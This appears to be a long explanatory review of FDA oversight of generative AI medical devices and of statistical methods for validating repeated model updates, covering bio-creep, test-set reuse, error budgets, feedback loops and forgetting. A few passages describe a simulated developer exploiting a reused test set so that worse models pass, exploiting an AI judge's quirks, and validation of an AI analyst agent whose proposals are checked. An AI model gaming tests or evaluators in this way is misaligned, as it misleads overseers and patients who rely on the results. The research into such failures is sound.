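The agency also asks how many cases a study needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, a manufacturer needs about 300 cases without a single dangerous answer. A device with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a 78% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer and failing the test. Larger studies reduce this problem but cost more, especially when clinicians have to grade every answer.

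### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a device after release. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. The manufacturer could also watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model. The agency asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those supervisors.

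The paper's most consequential question is whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this exchange. It argues that a study before approval covers one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any sales. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but its point about versions is correct.

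The exchange is reasonable for advice on rashes but hard to defend for advice on chest pain, because monitoring finds harm only after patients have been exposed to it, and may find rare harm slowly. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and has 50,000 conversations a month. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one each month, and about a 55% chance of seeing at least one within four months. By then, about 200 patients will have received dangerous advice. Reviewing every conversation that mentions chest pain would find some errors sooner, but only on topics that reviewers thought to check.

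The FDA's guidance on higher-risk and novel devices already allows data collected after approval to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but Lenz writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. A current pilot program called TEMPO goes further. It exempts participating companies from the requirements for authorization before sale while they collect data from actual use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

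### When the supplier changes the model

Monitoring matters most when a change comes from outside the manufacturer. The FDA asks how a manufacturer should detect and evaluate an update by its foundation model supplier. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes possible responses to device changes, ranging from only documenting the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to requiring FDA authorization before use. A PCCP could cover some changes, and the manufacturer would rerun the original benchmarks.

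Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The test would miss a change that affects only cases outside the test set, and it would detect other changes only after the new model had begun answering patients. Manufacturers can avoid both problems if the supplier guarantees access to the old version during testing.

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to help reviewers learn about the underlying model. The supplier would give the agency confidential information, and device manufacturers with the supplier's permission could refer to it in their applications. Innolitics lists the contents the FDA proposes, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups and commitments to give notice of updates. Brigid Bondoc of the law firm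 Morrison Foerster, speaking to MedTech Dive, compared this to the file that a maker of gel capsules submits so that the FDA can review drugs that use them.

A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device's manufacturer would still have to prove that its product works. The file might not help the manufacturer with testing either, because permission to refer to a confidential file does not include permission to read it. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose anything. A supplier that earns most of its revenue outside medicine may see little reason to take part.

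### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Much of the dispute is about who is responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive before the comment period closed that vendors must keep their products working well, which she said does not always happen, and that hospitals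 must vet the tools and use them responsibly. Some division of responsibility seems unavoidable, because a developer can test its model but may not know that a hospital has replaced a guideline in the device's document library.

The Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. Companies know their systems and could make the tests more realistic. But companies that help write the tests also learn what is in them, which makes secret test sets and independent graders more important.

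Industry and hospitals had already disagreed about monitoring. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device industry groups, including AdvaMed, argued in a 2025 FDA consultation on AI devices that existing controls after sale were sufficient. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* argues that current device rules do not fully account for bias, invented answers and drift. Existing controls mostly respond to design changes and reported problems, so a decline in a model's performance without either could go undetected.

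The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight, which is close to the FDA's approach. Others think the proposal covers too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. The discussion paper covers only medical devices, so a general chatbot that people use for medical advice could remain outside it.

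Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. U.S. states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that qualifies the way a doctor does raises the question of whether the states or the FDA should examine it.

### Whether the FDA has already cleared a language model

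On June 25, 2026, the California company UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it called the first medical software device to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Yet in September a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI-enabled device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign of one. Several generative products, including tools from Aidoc and RecovryAI, have breakthrough designation, but that status does not permit a company to sell them.

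FDA records confirm that the agency cleared UpDoc, but they do not mention a language model. The *510(k) Premarket Notification* database entry for K253281 lists a drug dose calculator with a PCCP, cleared on December 23, 2025. The device helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, the limits and the rules for changing the dose. The patient can report blood glucose, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice to a component called the UpDoc Agent, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's rules.

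The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every change under the plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. According to the summary published with the FDA's (2025) clearance letter, the company did no clinical testing and relied on software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and on the device's similarity to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad.

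The two public statements are compatible if UpDoc's language model only talks with the patient and the department does not count such a device as generative. Neither the department nor the FDA has said whether this is the explanation. The available record shows that the FDA has cleared a device that, according to its maker, uses a language model. It contains no evidence that the agency has accepted a language model's own clinical judgment or tested UpDoc's model as a language model.

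The conversation can still introduce risk when the dosing rules are fixed. If the agent records a spoken glucose reading of 150 as 250, the calculator will apply its rule to the wrong number. A default limit of 20% on each dose adjustment reduces the possible harm, but the public documents give no error rate for what the agent records. The FDA's proposed tests of rewording, repeated runs and accents would measure such errors. The tests would also apply to UpDoc's plan for future changes, which treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as an improvement to the user interface.

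## Theory and simulation of repeated model updates

A change control plan sets a test for every update, but a test that is sound for one update can fail over a series. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful update, and a developer submits 20 harmful updates and tests each on new data. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only five of the 20 are harmful, the chance is about 23%. Such series are more likely with software than with drugs because software is quick and easy to change.

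### Bio-creep under six approval policies

Bio-creep can occur even when every test gives the right answer. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it mathematically and in simulations. At each time point, the developer can propose any new model, including a worse one. A policy fixed in advance then uses newly collected patient data to decide whether the proposal replaces the current version. A proposal is acceptable compared with an earlier version if at least one performance measure improves and none falls by more than a set margin. The simulations used sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

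Requiring each update to improve sensitivity or specificity does not prevent both from declining over time. Suppose a model starts at 90% on both. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After 16 such updates, both have fallen to 80%. A comparison with the original model would have stopped the second update, because it left both measures below their starting values.

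One simulation used this pattern of slow decline. In another, proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset. The table gives sensitivity under each policy, and the results for specificity were similar.

| Policy | What it approves | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Growing dataset: average sensitivity |
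|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Every proposal | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | Proposals acceptable compared with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | Proposals acceptable compared with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | Proposals acceptable compared with all approved versions, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
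| BABR | As BAC, but with a limit that loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Reset lost about 7 points to bio-creep. Baseline avoided that loss but did badly when the performance of proposed updates rose and fell. In that scenario, the original model had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so Baseline kept approving versions that beat the original but were worse than the one in use. These results support the FDA's advice to compare each update with both the original and the previous version. A check against the previous version alone, like the subgroup check in Fibresolve's plan, can allow bio-creep if it includes a margin.

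Feng, Emerson and Simon proved limits on bad approvals only for BAC and BABR. They define a bad approval as one that lets through a version that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window below a chosen limit. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. BAC compares each proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each proposal uses up part of the allowance for bad approvals, and that part becomes available again once the window has moved on. BABR limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements, so a developer whose model has clearly improved gets a larger allowance.

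This protection delays improvements to the model. With a growing dataset, Blind approved 38 updates and BAC about two. Both ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but BAC's average over the run was 9.7 points lower than Blind's, which would mean 97 more missed cases for every 1,000 patients with the disease. Most of this gap comes from testing updates at all, since Reset, which uses ordinary tests at the 5% level, averaged only 1.5 points more than BAC. The first model had also learned from just 20 cases, so it had unusually large gains to make from updates, and a mature device would lose less by waiting.

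The proofs assume that patients and data sources stay the same. In one simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, and BAC approved updates that were better only temporarily. At the end of that run, the model approved by BAC had a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was about 2 percentage points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to control errors when the population shifts. Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. For regulators who want both lasting protection and fast approval, they suggest a partly automatic system may work better, such as a full expert review every couple of years with automatic approvals in between.

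### How a developer learns the test set

The policies above test each proposal on newly collected data. Where confirmed diagnoses are scarce, a developer may instead reuse one test set, but the results then leak information about it. Suppose an arbitrary change to a model happens to suit a few patients in the test set. The update passes, so the developer keeps the change and tries similar ones. After many rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of those patients, although nobody on the development team has seen their data.

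In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried to exploit the test. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The developer started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed a test with a 10% error level. At least one worse version passed in 75% of the runs.

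The performance measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Few developers try to fool a test, but the same bias can arise by accident. It appears whenever a developer uses one dataset both to choose an update and to evaluate it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tries to prevent this by splitting the data. A developer who trains a model on an AI judge's grades can similarly exploit the judge's quirks.

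### Fresh data, limited feedback and an error budget

The simplest remedy is to freeze the new version and then test it on cases nobody has used before. This prevents the leak, but there may not be enough new cases. Hellmeier and colleagues warn of this especially for rare outcomes. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a test with 100 positive cases needs about 100,000 patients. Some diagnoses also take a long time to confirm. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for early cancer that is judged by whether patients are diagnosed with cancer within 30 months. A developer who updated such a test every month would always be waiting for results.

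Fresh data also make scores harder to compare, because a new version may score higher only because its test cases are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, all of them FDA scientists, solve this by running the old version on the new test set as well. They define two quantities:

learning = score of new model on new data − score of old model on new data

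potential = score of old model on old data − score of old model on new data

The total change in score is learning minus potential. Suppose version 1 scores 0.6 on the first test set and version 2 scores 0.8 on the second. If version 1 also scores 0.8 on the second set, learning is zero and the whole rise comes from easier cases. The rise is due entirely to the new model if version 1 scores 0.6 on the second set. A third quantity, retention, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones, and a low value indicates forgetting.

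Burgon and colleagues tried these measures on a small image network, ResNet-18, which they updated four times as the source of its chest X-rays changed. In the run with the fastest change, the model's highest score came at the step with the lowest potential, so that score was due more to easier test cases than to a better model. In another run, they froze all but the network's last layer. The model's score fell with each update while its retention stayed steady, which indicated that it was failing to learn the new images rather than forgetting the old ones.

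If a developer has to reuse a test set, the tester can limit the feedback to "approved" or "not approved". The developer then learns much less than from an exact score, but still learns something. Over 15 tests, the possible sequences of answers contain 32,767 points at which the developer might submit a different version. The standard correction divides the permitted error equally among all of them. With a total of 10%, each test gets about 0.0003%, and few real improvements can pass at that level. Without any feedback, the correction would divide the error by 15, and each test would get 0.67%.

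An error budget can also be spent unequally across updates. Apart from a small reserve, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, divide a total budget δ so that update number r receives

δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates follow. With a budget of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the twentieth 0.008%. The chance of ever passing a harmful update then stays below 5%, compared with 64% in the opening example. But later updates need much stronger evidence, which for patient data means larger test sets. The formula also assumes fresh test data for each update.

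For a reused test set, Feng, Pennello and colleagues stretch the error budget by passing an update's share on to later tests when that update passes. They also use the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the tests are less independent than the standard correction assumes. Their strongest method requires the developer to specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model without feedback. The correction is smaller when the actual updates stay closer to that plan.

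*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* reports a simulation of 15 tests on 800 cases. The standard correction approved two updates on average and ended with an AUC of 0.75, while the method with the advance plan approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. The advance-plan method also did best on real intensive care data, where the model predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure, but its lead was smaller. A manufacturer with a PCCP has already had to describe its retraining, so it could adopt this method without much extra work.

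### Continual validation of AI analysts

Sun and colleagues applied their error budget to two AI agents that analyze data and keep changing. One analyzed bioequivalence studies, which test whether a product delivers a drug to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. A false claim meant declaring two products equivalent when they were not, or launching a feature that did not increase purchases. They aimed to keep the rate of false claims at or below 5% whenever the correct answer was no.

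The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The validator froze each proposal, ran it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer was no, and calculated an upper confidence limit for the rate of false claims, using that round's share of the error budget. The proposal went into use only if the limit was at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. Sun and colleagues compared this procedure, which they call continual validation, with four alternatives and ran each method 20 times.

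| Method | Check before an update goes into use | Drug studies: runs that used a version above 5% | Shopping app: runs that used a version above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | None | 100% | 60% |
| Improvement test | Detects more true effects than the current version | 100% | 95% |
| Static benchmark | Passes on the same simulated studies every time | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | Belongs to a list of options tested once at the start | 0% | 0% |
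| Continual validation | Passes on new simulated studies within the error budget | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, false claims reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the app. Under the improvement test, they reached 81.7% in the app, because an agent that claims an effect more often also detects more true effects. In one run of continual validation, the developer proposed checking the app's data every day, which raised false claims to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the developer proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

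Learn then Test was as safe as continual validation but less useful. Its versions reached 52% and 80% of the power (the chance of detecting a true effect) of an ideal procedure that approves only valid improvements, while continual validation reached 82% and 96%. The main criticism of PCCPs is that they cover only foreseeable changes. Learn then Test works like a plan with a closed list of modifications, whereas continual validation fixes the test in advance but not the modifications. Sun and colleagues suggest using their method within PCCPs, but the FDA currently wants each planned change to be specific.

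The method would be hard to transfer to most medical AI, because it needs an unlimited supply of realistic cases with known answers. By the paper's formula, if a version's true rate of false claims is one percentage point below the limit, about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario are enough to give it a 95% chance of passing in the first round, rising to about 41,000 by the tenth. A computer can generate that many drug studies, but no hospital can supply 41,000 new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses for every update. That many simulated patients could talk to a medical assistant, but someone would still have to show that they behave like real ones.

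The guarantee also covers only the simulated scenarios. Sun and colleagues checked the approved drug-study agents in 690 other scenarios, and the false-claim rate exceeded 5% in at most 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%. These scenarios all involved volunteers who dropped out for reasons related to their results, in datasets that the validator had not used. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot distinguish simulated studies from real ones. It requires the agent's memory to stay frozen while a version is in use, so it does not apply to a continuously learning model.

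One part of the work transfers more easily to agents in which a language model only chooses among fixed procedures and ordinary code computes each result. A tester can check the rule "return a positive result if any procedure does". If that rule produces few enough false positives, so will the agent, whichever language model it uses. A supplier could then update the model without the device's decisions needing a new test. The argument would not cover UpDoc's voice agent, which could mishear a glucose reading and so change the data as well as the choice of procedure.

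### Models that change their own training data

All these methods need a correct answer for every test case. Once a model is in use, it can influence those answers, because changing treatment changes the outcomes that hospitals record. The model's developer may later retrain it on those records. If doctors act on a correct alarm and save the patient, the alarm looks false in the record. Their response to a false alarm may also cause the outcome it predicted.

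Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a model's false alarms can become self-fulfilling. They trained models to predict death from 31,269 intensive care records, using logistic regression and combinations of decision trees, both far simpler than language models. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, they changed the recorded outcome to death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. They then retrained the model and reset its alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in 20% of survivors.

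Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die whatever the model predicts. A model with that false alarm rate wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If doctors always trust it, the new records contain 280 deaths instead of 100, and a model trained on them predicts death more often. In the simulation with full trust, the false alarm rate kept rising with each update. Testing only the AUC of each update would have missed this, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The logistic regression's ranking hardly changed, so its AUC stayed stable.

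The update method also mattered. Retraining on all data, including the original training set, slowed the rise. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new hospital records system. A common fix for drift can therefore make a feedback loop worse. A model that Adam and colleagues trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than one updated every year with the feedback loop, but worse than one updated on clean records.

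Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. It is extreme when doctors fully trust the model, because every false alarm then leads to a patient's death. When doctors trusted the model less, the false alarm rate rose more slowly. The feedback loop is more plausible for diagnoses, where a false alarm only has to influence what the radiologist writes.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues considered the earlier assumptions about doctors unrealistic and mainly studied correct alarms that save patients. Their paper appeared in 2022 as *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* and in its final version in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. In simulations using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they kept each model's sensitivity at 90% and varied the share of correct alarms that prevented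 the predicted outcome, starting at 5%.

In one experiment, a model for predicting death was retrained after each of a series of periods. When 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, specificity after one retraining was 27%, compared with 44% for a model that had no influence on care. Among 1,000 survivors, that is 730 false alarms instead of 560. This is a large effect for so few changed records. In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model would flag 90 of them, and its alarms would prevent four or five deaths. Because performance fluctuated widely between periods, the average over all retrainings is a safer guide. Average specificity fell from 60% with no influence on care to 48% when 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, and to 41% when half did.

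A model can also spoil the records used to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated an alarm for acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict death. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% when 5% of the kidney alarms were effective, and to 54% when half were. When the two models ran side by side and doctors acted on three quarters of the correct alarms, their response to one model's alarm often made the other model's prediction out of date. The share of predictions that were both current and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death.

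### Remedies for feedback loops and the limits of simulation

The two groups disagree on how well a developer can repair the data. Adam and colleagues found that leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false records. But in their data, leaving out flagged patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the result may not hold elsewhere. When Vaid and colleagues left out patients whose care the model had changed, retraining still reduced specificity. Leaving them out also removes many of the sickest patients, whose records matter most for training. Adding a marker for patients whose care had changed did not solve the problem either, because the retrained models relied too heavily on it.

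*MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning operations in healthcare, recommends choosing the model's complexity and alarm threshold carefully. A suitable threshold helps but is not enough, since false alarms kept rising in Adam and colleagues' simulation even though they reset the threshold after every update. Another proposal is to randomize some of a model's decisions so that its predictions do not determine all its future data. Adam and colleagues reject this for hospitals because clinicians would stop trusting a model that treated similar patients differently.

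van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe the use of prediction models for treatment decisions as having "causal blind spots". A prediction of who will die under usual care loses its meaning once the prediction changes that care. A developer could instead estimate each patient's risk with and without a particular treatment, but that requires knowing who received the treatment and why.

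Vaid and colleagues therefore want hospitals to record which predictions clinicians act on. Without such records, a developer cannot tell a false alarm from a prevented death. They conclude that no way of updating a model seems to preserve its performance in every setting. Never updating the model does not solve the problem either, because patients and practice change.

The strength of these loops in real hospitals depends on numbers the researchers had to assume. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* acknowledges that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how much good it will do. Both groups simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive care data. A generalist assistant can influence a doctor over a whole conversation, which is much harder to record than a response to an alarm. Good records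 could show how often clinicians follow a model's advice, but not what would have happened to the same patients without it. Estimating that reliably requires a comparison group, ideally in a randomized trial.

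## Retrospective comparisons of an updated model with the version it replaces

The simplest way to test a real update is to run the old and new versions on the same past patients' records. This puts nobody at risk, and the correct diagnoses are usually already known. One such comparison tested an update to Fibresolve, a device that analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease. Its maker, IMVARIA, updated the device under a PCCP.

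### Fibresolve version 2

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* compares two versions of a system on 300 patients, 83 of whom had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Version 1 uses only the patient's scan. Version 2 adds a second image model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
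|---|---|---|
| IPF patients detected (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The gain in sensitivity amounts to three patients overall and one among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind the device is intended for.

Because both versions assessed the same patients, the study could use paired tests, which depend only on the patients about whom the versions disagree, in this case 10. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the data don't establish that version 2 is better. The study reports p = 1.00 for its paired test, but that value fits a comparison of how often each version reported IPF (63 times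 for both), not of how often each was right.

Pairing also makes the result more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. With a separate group of 83 IPF patients for each version, it would have run from about −11 to +19.

Version 2 passed its non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points, and would have passed with a margin of 2. A 10-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 IPF patients, or a quarter of those version 1 detected. IMVARIA set the margin in advance from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. The margin therefore depends on the size of the original study, not on how many missed diagnoses are acceptable. A study with a quarter as many patients would have had an interval about twice as wide, which would have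 allowed a larger loss.

The plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's endpoints, apparently a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 had to detect at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients to show a sensitivity above 30% at the 5% level, so in this cohort the original sensitivity endpoint was much stricter than the margin. In a much larger cohort, a version with a true sensitivity of 32% could pass both tests.

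Data from the same 300 patients had supported the original authorization. Neither version trained on these patients, but the developers had version 1's results when they designed version 2, and those results could have influenced their choices. Using the cohort a third time would add to this problem. The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. The device's developers co-wrote the study, and the full design of version 2 is proprietary. Outsiders can request the two versions' outputs and check the calculations, but they would need IMVARIA's cooperation to test the device on new patients.

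If IMVARIA compares a third release only with version 2 and keeps the 10-point margin, sensitivity could fall to about 35%, lower than version 1's. If it compares the release only with version 1, sensitivity could fall to 31%. Comparing it with both versions, as the FDA recommends, limits bio-creep, but only weakly when the margin is this wide. A third release needs both comparisons, a tighter margin and new patients.

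### Updates that only seem to help

Fibresolve's developers evaluated one planned change. If a developer instead tries many changes and keeps the best, that change may look better only by chance. Sunaryono measured how often this happens. The current model combined decision trees, and there were usually 173 candidate updates, which changed its decision threshold or combined it with other simple models. A "naive" rule accepted the best candidate whenever it beat the current model on the data used to choose the candidate. Sunaryono then compared the two on reserved data and counted an accepted update as a false improvement if it did no better than the current model.

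Across five collections of datasets, most of them not medical, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted by the naive rule were false improvements. This share was highest when the apparent gain was small, at 38% to 64% for gains of up to half a percentage point, compared with at most 4% for gains above 2 points.

Sunaryono's alternative, BRIDGE, uses the same labeled cases in four steps:

1. It splits 1,800 cases into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two parts and scores it on the third. It does this three times, so that each part serves once for scoring.
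2. It pools the three sets of scores and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance.
3. It accepts an update only if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed half a percentage point.
4. If the update passes, it chooses the final candidate again using all 1,800 cases.

At most 1.7% of the updates BRIDGE accepted were false improvements, but it rejected between 20% and 66% of the worthwhile updates that the naive rule accepted. Reserving part of the data for a final test kept false improvements about as rare, but BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates. Because of step 4, the candidate that goes into use may differ from the ones BRIDGE scored.

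The clinical part covers 12 prediction tasks from six sources, including mammography, intensive care and health surveys. Sunaryono scored updates by net benefit, counting one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. By this measure, 20.0% of the updates the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted. But all of these false improvements came from two survey programs, and the difference across the six sources was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). When updates were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the naive rule was wrong only 0.3% of the time, which left few errors for BRIDGE to prevent.

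The updates that BRIDGE accepted also increased the workload, raising the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. This added 91 correct flags and 197 false alarms. If four false alarms offset one correct flag, the net gain is equivalent to about 42 correct flags. A clinic without enough staff to follow up 386 patients would not see that gain. Part of the gain came from correcting a decision threshold that had never suited the four-to-one weighting. The clinical run followed an earlier run on the same tasks, which had used a different measure and failed. The study did not test BRIDGE on raw images or foundation models.

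### Newly wrong cases and forgetting

A real improvement in average accuracy can still harm some patients. Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 80% to 82%. The update may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 120 and introduced 100. The second update is riskier because doctors may still trust the model on cases it used to get right. The negative flip rate measures this risk as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It is 0% for the first update and 10% for the second.

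For Fibresolve, the rate is 2 in 300, or 0.7%. The published confidence intervals imply that version 2 missed IPF in one patient in whom version 1 had detected it, and wrongly reported IPF in one patient in whom version 1 had correctly ruled it out. Two cases are too few to show which kinds of patients are at risk.

Forgetting, the loss of an old ability through new training, is more systematic. A common measure is backward transfer:

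backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final score − score just after learning the task)

A negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive value means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) applies a similar measure to systems whose memory changes while their parameters stay the same. In the invented example below, a developer trains an X-ray classifier on images from three hospitals in turn.

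| Version | Latest training data | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B | Accuracy at hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital A | 90% | | |
| 2 | Hospital B | 82% | 88% | |
| 3 | Hospital C | 89% | 85% | 91% |

The final scores are 1 point lower at hospital A and 3 points lower at hospital B, so backward transfer is −2 points. This average does not show the 8-point loss at hospital A while version 2 was in use. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On several measures of image quality, plain training on one dataset after another had the backward transfer closest to zero, but on one of those measures its largest drop during the sequence was five times that of the paper's proposed method. Because patients depend on each version of a medical device, it needs a check after every release.

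*CARL-CXR* (2026) tested forgetting in chest X-ray models trained first on images from a Boston hospital and then on images from Stanford. All the models used the same frozen image network, Swin-Large. AUC on the Boston images fell from 0.752 to 0.707 with an established method, Learning without Forgetting. It fell by only 0.012 with the paper's own method, which adds small trainable modules and selects one for each image. But Learning without Forgetting did better on the Stanford images, so a developer who tested only on the newest data would have preferred it.

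### One update, many tasks

Forgetting can be severe when a generalist model's new task differs greatly from its earlier ones. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, a model that handles images and text, on an eye-disease dataset and then on questions about pathology images. With LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, performance on the eye-disease dataset fell by more than 50%. It fell by more than 20% with a variant of LoRA and by 5% with the paper's own method.

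An updated model may lose an ability that isn't medical. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* reports that models trained further on clinical notes began to ignore instructions. A test of medical knowledge alone could miss this loss.

Updating a model does not always cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports on language models that researchers trained further on clinical text and then merged with the original models. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model's average score on general German-language tests was at least as high as the original's.

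*An Empirical Analysis of Continual Learning for Heterogeneous Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) divides each task's drop from its best score by that best score, so that losses can be compared across tasks with different scoring scales. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) tests 11 ways of updating biomedical language models in eight task orders, because the order of training can affect the results. In these tests, simply fine-tuning on each new dataset caused losses on earlier tasks.

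*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to release an update, which these measures of loss do not provide. The developer divides the test cases into slices, such as report writing, drug advice and triage, and sets the largest loss it will tolerate on each. Both versions answer the same cases, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a non-inferiority test on every slice.

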